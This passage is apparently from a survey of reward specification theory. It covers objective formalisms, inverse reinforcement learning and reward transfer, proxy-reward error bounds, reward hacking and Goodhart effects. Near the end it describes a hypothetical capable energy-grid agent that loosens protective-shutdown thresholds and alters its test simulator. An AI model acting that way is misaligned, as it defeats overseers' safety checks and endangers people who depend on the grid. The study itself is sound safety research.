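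This procedure is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It finds the optimum if the objective is smooth and concave, meaning that a mixture never scores less than the average of its parts. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, and each round requires solving one ordinary MDP. The field is called convex reinforcement learning because maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex. Subramani and colleagues cite work by Zahavy and others as an example. Designers can use such objectives to make an agent explore widely or match an expert's occupancy measure.

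The last reward in the sequence cannot replace the objective. It gives −1 in both rooms, so a robot that planned from this reward alone might never leave the kitchen. For a building with a different layout, the designer has to keep the original function and rerun the whole sequence.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, including most of those above. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Five of the formalisms can each express a task that none of the other four can:

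- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus or penalty that depends on how the policy spreads its choices in each state, for instance to reward unpredictability.
- Non-linear Markov rewards apply a function to the expected return. They can make all policies with at least a 50% chance of success equally good, where an ordinary reward would favour the highest chance.
- Reward machines give graded rewards for patterns in the history.
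- LTL allows sudden jumps. A policy that never enters C scores 1, while a policy with a tiny chance of entering it at every step scores 0. With a reward machine, small changes in the policy always make small differences to the score.
- Limit-average rewards rank policies by their reward per step in the long run.

LTL and limit-average rewards also each fail to express some preferences between policies. An LTL formula is either true or false, so it cannot rank three policies in strict order if each has only one possible sequence of events. Limit-average rewards are unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning, so a robot that breaks a vase on its first day can score as well as one that never breaks anything.

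Some formalisms are more expressive than all five, but only because they leave almost everything to the designer. A direct ranking of all policies can express any objective by definition, but the designer has to rank infinitely many policies. Outer rules on several rewards can express any function of the occupancy measure if there is one reward for each possible transition, which means 40,000 rewards for 100 states and four actions. An inner rule on a single reward can reproduce any scoring of individual courses of events. The proof chooses rewards so that each course of events has a different return, then uses the non-linear function to map each return to the desired score. Such a function doesn't help with planning, because similar returns can have completely different scores.

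Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness but only suspect the claim about optimisation, as they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise. The hardness result of Prajapat and colleagues supports this suspicion for one formalism, functions of whole courses of events, because these include rewards with diminishing returns.

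The comparison is also limited to a constant discount and to policies that depend only on the present state. An agent with a reward machine usually sees the machine's state too, and needs that information to remember its first direction. Subramani and colleagues expect many of the results, but not all, to hold for policies that depend on history.

Most methods for learning an objective from people assume Markov rewards, a practical advantage that a ranking by expressiveness leaves out. Subramani and colleagues found only preliminary work on learning reward machines, LTL formulas or limit-average rewards from data. Written principles cannot be compared by expressiveness, because they do not rank policies until some system interprets the text.

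### Planning cost and reuse

Each representation below describes the objective separately from the dynamics, so a designer can keep it when the environment changes. What could go wrong after the change depends on the representation.

| Representation | What it adds to a Markov reward | Planning cost | Reuse under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | finite memory of events | ordinary planning on states × machine states | keep the machine and replan; the event detector must still work |
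| LTL formula | requirements on an infinite future | polynomial in the number of combined states, but the automaton can be huge | keep the formula; tiny errors in the new model can ruin the plan |
| Constraint | a limit that no amount of reward can outweigh | a linear programme with one more line per limit | keep the limit; there may be no policy that meets it |
| Outer rule on several rewards | balance or strict priority between average scores | one or a few linear programmes for the rules above; can be much harder for others | keep the rewards and the rule; recompute the trade-off |
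| Inner rule on several rewards | balance within each course of events, attitudes to risk | ordinary planning with running totals in the state | keep the rewards and the rule; the totals must stay in the state |
| Concave objective on occupancies | even coverage, exploration, matching an expert | a sequence of ordinary planning problems | keep the objective and repeat the sequence; the last reward is not enough |

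## Inference theory: when a reward learned from behaviour carries over to a new environment

People often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down as a reward, a formula or a limit. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from their behaviour, which an agent can then use to plan in other environments. But many rewards explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell noted, and rewards that make the same actions optimal in one environment can make different actions optimal in another.

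### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In a process that never ends, a reward that is the same at every step makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrator. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and define

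$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory the added terms cancel, because each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. (If the process ends, the potential must be zero from then on.) The cancellation doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so the optimal policies stay the same under any dynamics, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

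An optimal demonstrator leaves even more freedom than this. For rewards that depend on the state and action, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the full set that makes a policy optimal:

$$r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state. $A(s,a)$ is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes, and zero or any negative number for the others. $V$ is the optimal value function for $r$, and $A$ gives the optimal advantages. The advantage of an action is the change in expected return from taking it first instead of the best action. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, averaged over the possible next states. Watching the demonstrator shows which actions have zero advantage, but not how bad the others are.

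### The dry-weather expert on ice

If $V$ is zero everywhere, the reward consists of the advantages alone. At the river in dry weather, the bridge is worth 8 and the road 5.39, so the advantages at the fork are 0 and −2.61. The later moves on the road involve no choice, so their advantage is 0. A learner that watches someone cross by the bridge on dry days could therefore return a reward of 0 for the bridge and −2.61 for the road. In dry weather this reward is as good as the true one. On ice, a planner with a perfect model still gets 0 for the bridge and −2.61 for the road, so it crosses the bridge, as an agent that copied the policy would.

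Four rewards that all put the bridge 2.61 ahead in dry weather show when replanning works:

| Reward | Bridge holds | Bridge breaks | First move on road | Bridge's lead on ice | Choice on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | −11 | −1 | −2.39 | road |
| True reward, shaped on each transition | 1 | −19 | −2.61 | −2.39 | road |
| Advantages | 0 | 0 | −2.61 | 2.61 | bridge |
| True reward, averaged over outcomes | 8 | 8 | −1 | 2.61 | bridge |

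The second reward uses the dry-weather value function as its potential. It looks quite different from the true reward, but it gives the right answer on ice because the shaping still cancels. The third reward is the second reward's dry-weather average, $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 19 = 0$, which stays at 0 when the probabilities change. The last reward uses a single average for stepping onto the bridge and is consistent with everything the traveller does on dry days.

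Averaging causes errors even when the original reward doesn't depend on where a move leads. Each move on the road has a reward of −1 wherever it leads, apart from the payment at the goal. Suppose a new shortcut takes the first move straight to the last stretch, which is worth 9. The road is then worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$, or 0.9 less than the dry bridge. Shaping on the transition gives the new move $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 - 8 = -0.9$, which is correct. Shaping folded into a state-action reward still gives −2.61, because it includes the value of the middle stretch, where the move used to lead.

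### Reward or bias?

So far, the traveller has always chosen the best route. Real people make mistakes, and a learner that doesn't know what kind faces a further problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed in 2018. The blog post *Reward learning summary* models a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into policies. The learner observes only the resulting policy $p(R)$. Any pair of reward and planner that produces this policy could explain the person's behaviour, and once the learner knows the policy, further observation cannot rule out any of these pairs.

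At least three pairs explain why someone takes the bridge every dry day:

- They want to arrive and they plan well.
- They want the opposite of everything in the true reward, and always choose the worst plan for getting it.
- They have no preferences about the journey and take bridges out of habit.

When there is ice, an agent that acts on the first explanation takes the road, while one that acts on the second takes the bridge because the reversed reward favours falling in.

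A preference for simple explanations, which normally gets around results of this kind, fails here because "choose the worst plan" is about as short an instruction as "choose the best", and explaining behaviour as habit requires no reward at all. Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as showing that a learner that infers planner and reward together, and prefers the pair to be jointly simple, always has degenerate solutions available. According to the blog post, the real difficulty is systematic bias in people's choices rather than random noise.

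One reader replied that the learner could favour planners that would earn a high reward on average if given a reward at random, because such planners are more likely to exist. This would rule out the traveller who always picks the worst plan. But it is still an assumption about people, and it is not enough to determine whether someone who keeps postponing a dentist's appointment is procrastinating or would really rather not go. The post itself proposes using what people believe about their own values and errors. If a traveller says that taking the bridge was a mistake, the learner can treat that as evidence about the planner. Even then, according to the post, people's values remain underdefined and open to manipulation, and settling them is closer to defining values than to discovering them.

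The theorem rules out inferring a reward with no assumptions about the planner. All the positive results below start by assuming one.

### What a noisy expert reveals

The most common assumption is that people choose better actions more often. In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the expected sum of rewards plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly they spread them over the actions. The advantages, now including this entropy bonus, are then

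$$A(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

up to an adjustment of $V$. With $\lambda = 1$, the traveller takes the dry bridge 93% of the time, because a lead of 2.61 makes it $e^{2.61} \approx 13.6$ times as likely as the road. A learner that observes these frequencies can calculate the lead. An expert who never took the road would not have revealed it.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that the behaviour of such an expert determines $A$ completely but gives no information about $V$. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restate the result in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any choice of $V$, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with that value function. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 reward values to find, and the expert's behaviour leaves 100 degrees of freedom.

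Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for rewards on full transitions, both for this model and for Boltzmann rationality, in which the action probabilities depend on the ordinary optimal action values. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. The last reward in the table is an example.

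Neither change matters if the agent stays in the same environment with the same discount, since both preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They prove that if a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour will score 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new environment.

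The river example shows how a small change can do this. Subtracting $k$ from the reward when the bridge holds and adding $19k$ when it breaks leaves the dry-weather average at 8 for every $k$. If the chance of holding falls from 0.95 to 0.949, the average becomes $7.98 + 0.02k$, which is about 28 for $k = 1000$ and about −12 for $k = -1000$. Few people would find such rewards plausible, but behaviour on dry days cannot rule them out, so any limit on the size or form of the reward has to come from another source.

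Changing the discount causes the same problem. If the learned reward contains shaping for the discount $\gamma_1$ and the agent plans with $\gamma_2$, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the agent receives an extra $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. If the potential $\Phi$ is large enough, this extra reward outweighs the true reward.

The learner can also have the wrong model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate find that a learner using the Boltzmann model can misjudge how noisy the demonstrator's behaviour is and still rank policies correctly. If the learner assumes twice the actual noise, it infers twice the actual lead for the bridge, but all leads double, so the ranking stays the same. No other error is certain to preserve the whole ranking. Even a small mistake about the demonstrator's discount or the dynamics of their environment can produce a very large error in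 the inferred reward.

### Learning from two environments

Watching the same person in two environments removes much of the ambiguity. On icy days the traveller takes the bridge only about 8% of the time, so the learner can infer that the road is now 2.39 better. Between dry and icy days, the bridge's lead over the road dropped by 5 and its chance of holding dropped by 0.25. A fall must therefore be $5/0.25 = 20$ worse than a safe arrival by the bridge, which matches the true rewards of −11 and 9. The learner could not have inferred this difference from dry days alone, however many it observed.

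For rewards on states and actions, Rolland and colleagues work out when two experts are enough. Each expert's policy gives its own expression for the shared reward. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state and action,

$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a) V_1(s') - V_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a) V_2(s') = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

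These are linear equations in $2N$ unknown values, where $N$ is the number of states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. The learner can therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank $2N - 1$, which means 199 independent equations for 100 states. Cao and colleagues gave an equivalent condition that is difficult to check.

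Two experts with different discounts can be enough even if the environment's dynamics are the same for both, provided the available actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. But both experts must have the same reward for each state and action. At the river, the average reward for stepping onto the bridge depends on the weather, so the designer would first have to make the far bank and the water separate states, each with its own reward.

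Some features of a reward cannot be learned by observing experts, however many there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions. Suppose the weather is part of the state and the traveller enjoys sunshine. The traveller's choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so it can't reveal this preference. The gap is harmless while the agent cannot affect the weather, but it would matter if an agent with the learned reward could.

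Restricting the form of the reward also helps. A reward that is a weighted sum of a few known features has fewer unknowns, and Rolland and colleagues adapt their rank condition to this case. Another restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) cites 2017 work by Kareem Amin and colleagues that identifies such rewards up to a constant.

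The state-only restriction usually rules out shaping because different actions lead to next states with different potentials, which makes the expected shaping term depend on the action. If the actions differ too little in their effects, some shaping remains possible. For a single noisy expert, the condition for preventing this is that only a constant potential has, in every state, the same expected next value under every action. The person's actual reward must also depend only on the state. A state-only reward cannot express a dislike of pressing a particular button if the state does not record the press.

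### When two environments are almost the same

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly, but a finite number of demonstrations gives only estimates. Suppose the second set of days at the river had been slightly damp instead of icy, with a 0.94 chance of holding. The bridge's lead would be 2.41 instead of 2.61, and $0.2/0.01$ again gives 20. But an error of 0.1 in either lead would change the answer by 10, compared with only 0.4 for icy days.

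Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case where this fails badly. The case has two states, two actions, a true reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the first expert's environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second expert's, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

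The first expert's actions have no effect, so that expert chooses at random under any reward on states, including the negated reward (the true reward multiplied by −1). The second expert's actions have almost no effect. With $\beta = 0.01$, the expert takes the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while an expert with the negated reward would take it about 49.8% of the time. It takes about 200,000 observed choices to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The negated reward therefore fits both experts almost perfectly, although the rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

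In a third environment, where the agent's actions fully determine the next state, an agent with the negated reward tries to avoid the rewarded state. It loses about 4.81 in discounted return, where earning 1 at every step would total 10. Limiting the learner to state-only rewards would not have prevented this, because the negated reward also depends only on the state.

The remedy is to measure how different the two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged form a subspace of the space of all rewards. The rank condition holds when the two subspaces share only the constant rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead use the principal angles between the subspaces, which generalise the angle between two lines. With two lines, estimation error turns each into a band, and the true reward lies where the bands overlap. The overlap is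 small if the lines cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel it is long and thin, and two rewards at opposite ends of it can be very different.

The first principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the second one, $\theta_2$, is what counts. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions, an agent that plans with this reward is within

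$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and on the form of the entropy bonus. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the bound about 66 times worse.

A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics close to the expert's own. The error bound depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations cannot bring the bound to zero unless the angle is also zero. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and Abate, who allow rewards of any size and measure how differently they rank policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards, which rules out $k = 1000$ at the river, and measure how much return the agent loses.

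The guarantees are too weak to use as they stand. For the usual entropy bonus with two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the bound on $\varepsilon$ contains a factor of about two trillion, which grows as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. They describe their conditions as sufficient in the worst case and leave open whether the conditions are necessary. They also expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for fully optimal experts.

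The qualitative prediction did hold in their experiment. They learned rewards from two experts on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned rewards transferred better to both a south wind and a windless grid with the actions switched around. So a developer who can collect demonstrations in two places should choose places where the same actions have clearly different effects.

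### Planning with the average of all rewards that fit

A learner with one expert, one environment and no further information still has to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Many algorithms return the first one they find, which works only by luck. The learner could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, but this can be overly conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average loss over the rewards that fit.

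A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average of those rewards. The planner therefore only has to find this average reward, or centroid, and plan with it as usual.

The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so the average depends on where the learner cuts it off. Allowing every reward between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli put the limits on the value function and the advantages instead, which gives all the relevant policies equal weight in the expert's environment. For the maximum causal entropy model, if the expert visits every state, the centroid is then, up to scale,

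$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The general formula for rewards that fit shows why. $V$ ranges evenly over positive and negative values, so it averages to zero, and only the advantages remain. For the traveller who takes the dry bridge 93% of the time, the centroid gives −0.07 to the bridge and −2.68 to the road. The difference is 2.61, as before, and the agent crosses the bridge when it is icy.

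In the states the expert visited, the centroid for an optimal expert gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other action. In simulations on a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, agents that planned with the centroids tried to repeat the expert's actions in those states. That is sensible if the person cared about the actions themselves, but most people walk to a shop because they want to get there.

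Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and no other knowledge about the reward. They use the even weighting as a mathematical device and do not claim that people's rewards follow it. They also note that earlier work on adversarial IRL found that the log-probability reward causes errors in new environments and added assumptions to avoid them. The method is so far limited to small environments with a finite list of states. Its average-case argument is sound, but it leaves out our knowledge that people dislike falling into the river, which is the knowledge the agent needs on ice.

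### What remains of the claim that rewards are transferable

Ng and Russell's claim holds for a person's true reward, as long as that reward assigns a number to each transition and the states record everything that matters. It also holds for any reward that differs from the true one only by shaping on full transitions and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate prove that these are exactly the rewards that, whatever the dynamics, give the same ranking as the true reward to gambles over courses of events from the same starting state.

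A reward learned from one person in one environment is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. It may contain only what is already in the person's policy, like the advantages in the river example, in which case replanning with it takes more computation but adds no information. How well the reward fits the demonstrations doesn't show whether it will carry over, because rewards that do and rewards that don't fit equally well.

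The missing information can come from a second environment, a justified restriction on the reward or a direct question. In the river example, one comparison between gambles, of the kind that Bowling and colleagues use, is enough, and nobody has to demonstrate on ice. The traveller might say that the bridge and the road would be equally good if the bridge had a 0.82 chance of holding. At a 0.95 chance, the bridge leads the road by 2.61. Dividing 2.61 by 0.13, the difference between the two chances, shows that a fall is about 20 worse than a safe crossing.

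## Theory of error: what optimisation does to a slightly wrong reward

A number in a reward function can be wrong because a designer set it badly or a learning algorithm inferred it badly. The agent then plans well for a proxy reward that differs from the true one. How much true reward it loses depends on where the errors are and whether its plans lead it there.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose that for every state and action the proxy $\tilde R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $R$. For any single policy, the two expected returns then differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be the expected returns under the true and proxy rewards, and let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the policies that maximise them. Then

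$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \tilde J(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \tilde J(\tilde\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J(\tilde\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ is optimal for the proxy. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) credit Müller (1997) with a more general result that also covers errors in the dynamics.

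The loss can be as large as the formula gives. Suppose an agent must permanently choose one of two jobs with true rewards of 1.1 and 0.9 per step, and the proxy assigns both a reward of 1. If the agent picks the worse job, it loses 0.2 at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 2, which matches the formula for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The bound is still reassuring when compared with the maximum return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a reward error of 0.01 reduces the return by at most 2% of that maximum. Errors in the dynamics can do much more harm. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the largest possible error in a policy's estimated value when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where the maximum return is 100, a reward error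 of 0.01 can change the estimate by 1, while sending 1% of the probability to the wrong next state at every step can change it by about 50.

### Why the premise rarely holds

The bound requires a limit on the largest error in any state. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Developers usually measure the average error on a dataset instead, and that average can be tiny even if the reward is badly wrong in rare cases.

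A large $\varepsilon$ can also be harmless, as when it comes only from potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) therefore introduces EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and positive scaling. The paper uses this distance to bound the loss from optimising the wrong reward. *STARC* (2023) argues that the bound does not cover the kind of loss that usually matters in practice. The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be above zero when they rank all policies identically under any dynamics.

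### The wrong penalty for a fall

Suppose the designer at the river sets the penalty for a fall at 1 instead of 10. If the bridge holds with probability $p$, its true value is $20p - 11$, but under the proxy it is

$$-1 + 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 2$$

The road involves no falls, so it is worth 5.39 under both rewards.

| Chance that the bridge holds | Bridge, true value | Bridge, proxy value | Proxy's choice | Loss |
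|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (dry) | 8 | 8.45 | bridge | 0 |
| 0.85 (wet) | 6 | 7.35 | bridge | 0 |
| 0.70 (icy) | 3 | 5.7 | bridge | 2.39 |
| 0.50 (half the planks missing) | −1 | 3.5 | road | 0 |

On ice, the agent takes the bridge, which is worth 3, instead of the road, which is worth 5.39. The error in the reward adds 9 to the bridge's value for each expected fall. In dry weather this adds $0.05 \times 9 = 0.45$, which doesn't change the agent's choice because the bridge is already the best route. On ice it adds 2.7, which is more than the road's true lead of 2.39.

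Dry-weather tests could not have revealed the error, because in dry weather the agent takes the bridge under any penalty between 0 and about 62. The proxy gives the wrong answer only when $p$ is between about 0.67 and 0.82, so a test on a badly broken bridge would not have revealed the error either.

The general bound is too loose to be much help here. On ice, the average reward for stepping onto the bridge is wrong by 2.7, so the formula allows a loss of 54. It assumes that the error recurs at every step, but this agent can fall only once. Using the average error on past data as $\varepsilon$ would instead make the bound too low. If one recorded transition in a thousand is a fall and the proxy is right about the rest, the average error is 0.009, which would give a maximum loss of 0.18.

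### Proxies that can never mislead

Instead of measuring a proxy's errors, one could require that it never rank two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if there are two policies such that the first has the higher return under one reward and the second has the higher return under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

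Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward for each room is 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the one room it leaves out is worth no more than either room it counts. Rounding can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses a true preference. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

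These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that omits the kitchen scores a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, at 0.5 and one that always cleans only the kitchen at 0. Their true scores are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest, and unless the directions agree, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

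For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, a safe and non-trivial proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues prove this by starting from the true reward and changing it gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The procedure requires the true reward, so it doesn't help a designer who lacks it.

The theorem is compatible with the bound on the loss. A proxy that is within a tiny $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere is usually hackable, because any reversal counts, however small the loss in true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to come across. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is not going to solve climate change. Their more ambitious conclusion,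 that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, has the same weakness.

*Correlated Proxies* uses a definition that is closer to what people worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some reference policy visits, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy. For example, a reference policy that tosses a coin between the two routes on ice has an average true return of 4.2. On the transitions it visits, the true reward and the proxy with the wrong penalty correlate above 0.9, yet optimising the proxy reduces the true return to 3. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense.

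### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

Optimising a proxy reward often helps at first and does harm later, and developers see this in practice too. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the pattern using the geometry of occupancy measures. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until the policy reaches a limit on what the agent can do, then moves it along that limit.

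Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for each room it cleans and 1 for each litre of detergent it uses, while people value a clean room at 1 and a litre of detergent at −0.2. The house has three rooms and the robot has ten litres. At first, training increases both quantities at the same rate, which raises the true return because each clean room adds more than a litre of detergent subtracts. At three rooms and three litres, the true return is 2.4. No rooms are left to clean, so further training can increase only the detergent use. When the robot has used all ten litres, the proxy return has risen from 6 to 13 and the true return has fallen to 1.

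*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes stopping training early. The designer must know an upper bound, $\theta$ degrees, on the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards. Any movement within $90 - \theta$ degrees of the proxy's direction then also raises the true return. Here the rewards are about 56 degrees apart, so the limit is 34 degrees. After the third room, training turns 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so the designer should stop there. The robot keeps its true return of 2.4, although planning with the true reward would give 3.

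### A perfect fit with a bad result

More data does not help if people's judgements reflect something other than the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward learned from comparisons in which people take long-run prospects into account. In its model, the best-fitting reward is the optimal value function plus a constant, so the agent receives reward for being in a promising position.

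Its example has three states, which we can picture as a street, a queue and a counter. Each step in the street earns 0 and leads to the queue with probability 0.1 if the agent looks for one. Each step in the queue earns −1, and the agent can stay or move on to the counter, which earns 10 and leads back to the street. The best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step. If we set the street's value to 0, the queue has a value of 7.5, because it leads to the counter, which has a value of 9.25. An agent that treats these values as rewards gets 7.5 per step for staying in the queue and an average of only about 1.4 for going round the cycle. It therefore stays in the queue for ever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, even though the learned reward fits the comparisons perfectly.

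### Capability and catastrophe

These results leave open how bad the outcome can get. In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argued that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to cause a catastrophe. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.
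- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- Whether an outcome is good is independent of whether the agent can attain it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the value of the best policy that someone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the value when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. They expect $\bar V$ to be far lower than $V_0$, since the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary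 purpose. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with the given probabilities, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the second baseline. $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. The term $p$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach a single named safe outcome, so the designer in effect has to list about $1/p$ of them for the agent to expect to reach one.

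Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that manages an energy grid. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula can give much smaller totals. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ of one in a million and $p$ of one in a billion, the requirement is about nine billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Collecting that data would still take at least that many comparisons, since each provides at most one bit. For $D$ to reach a terabyte at this threshold, the baseline would have to be a decimal with nearly five trillion zeros after the point.

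The assumption that rewards are independent is the least realistic, because people and reward models generalise from one outcome to similar ones. A second theorem groups outcomes into cells with the same reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this grouping hardly helps, since similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. But if a cell had a billion outcomes, each attainable independently with a chance of one in a billion, the agent would have a 63% chance of being able to reach the cell, and the factor $1/p$ would drop from a billion to about 1.6. The theorem therefore identifies a real mechanism, but it is still unclear how much information a safe reward needs in practice.

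The claim about capability is that competence makes an agent dangerous. Random behaviour on the energy grid would probably achieve nothing, whereas a very capable agent rewarded for avoiding outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, shows that under mild conditions even a little information is useful if the agent optimises weakly enough. For any positive number of bits, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than $V_0$, but the theorem does not show how to find either. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusions apply to systems trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen, because such systems do not explicitly maximise a reward once in use.

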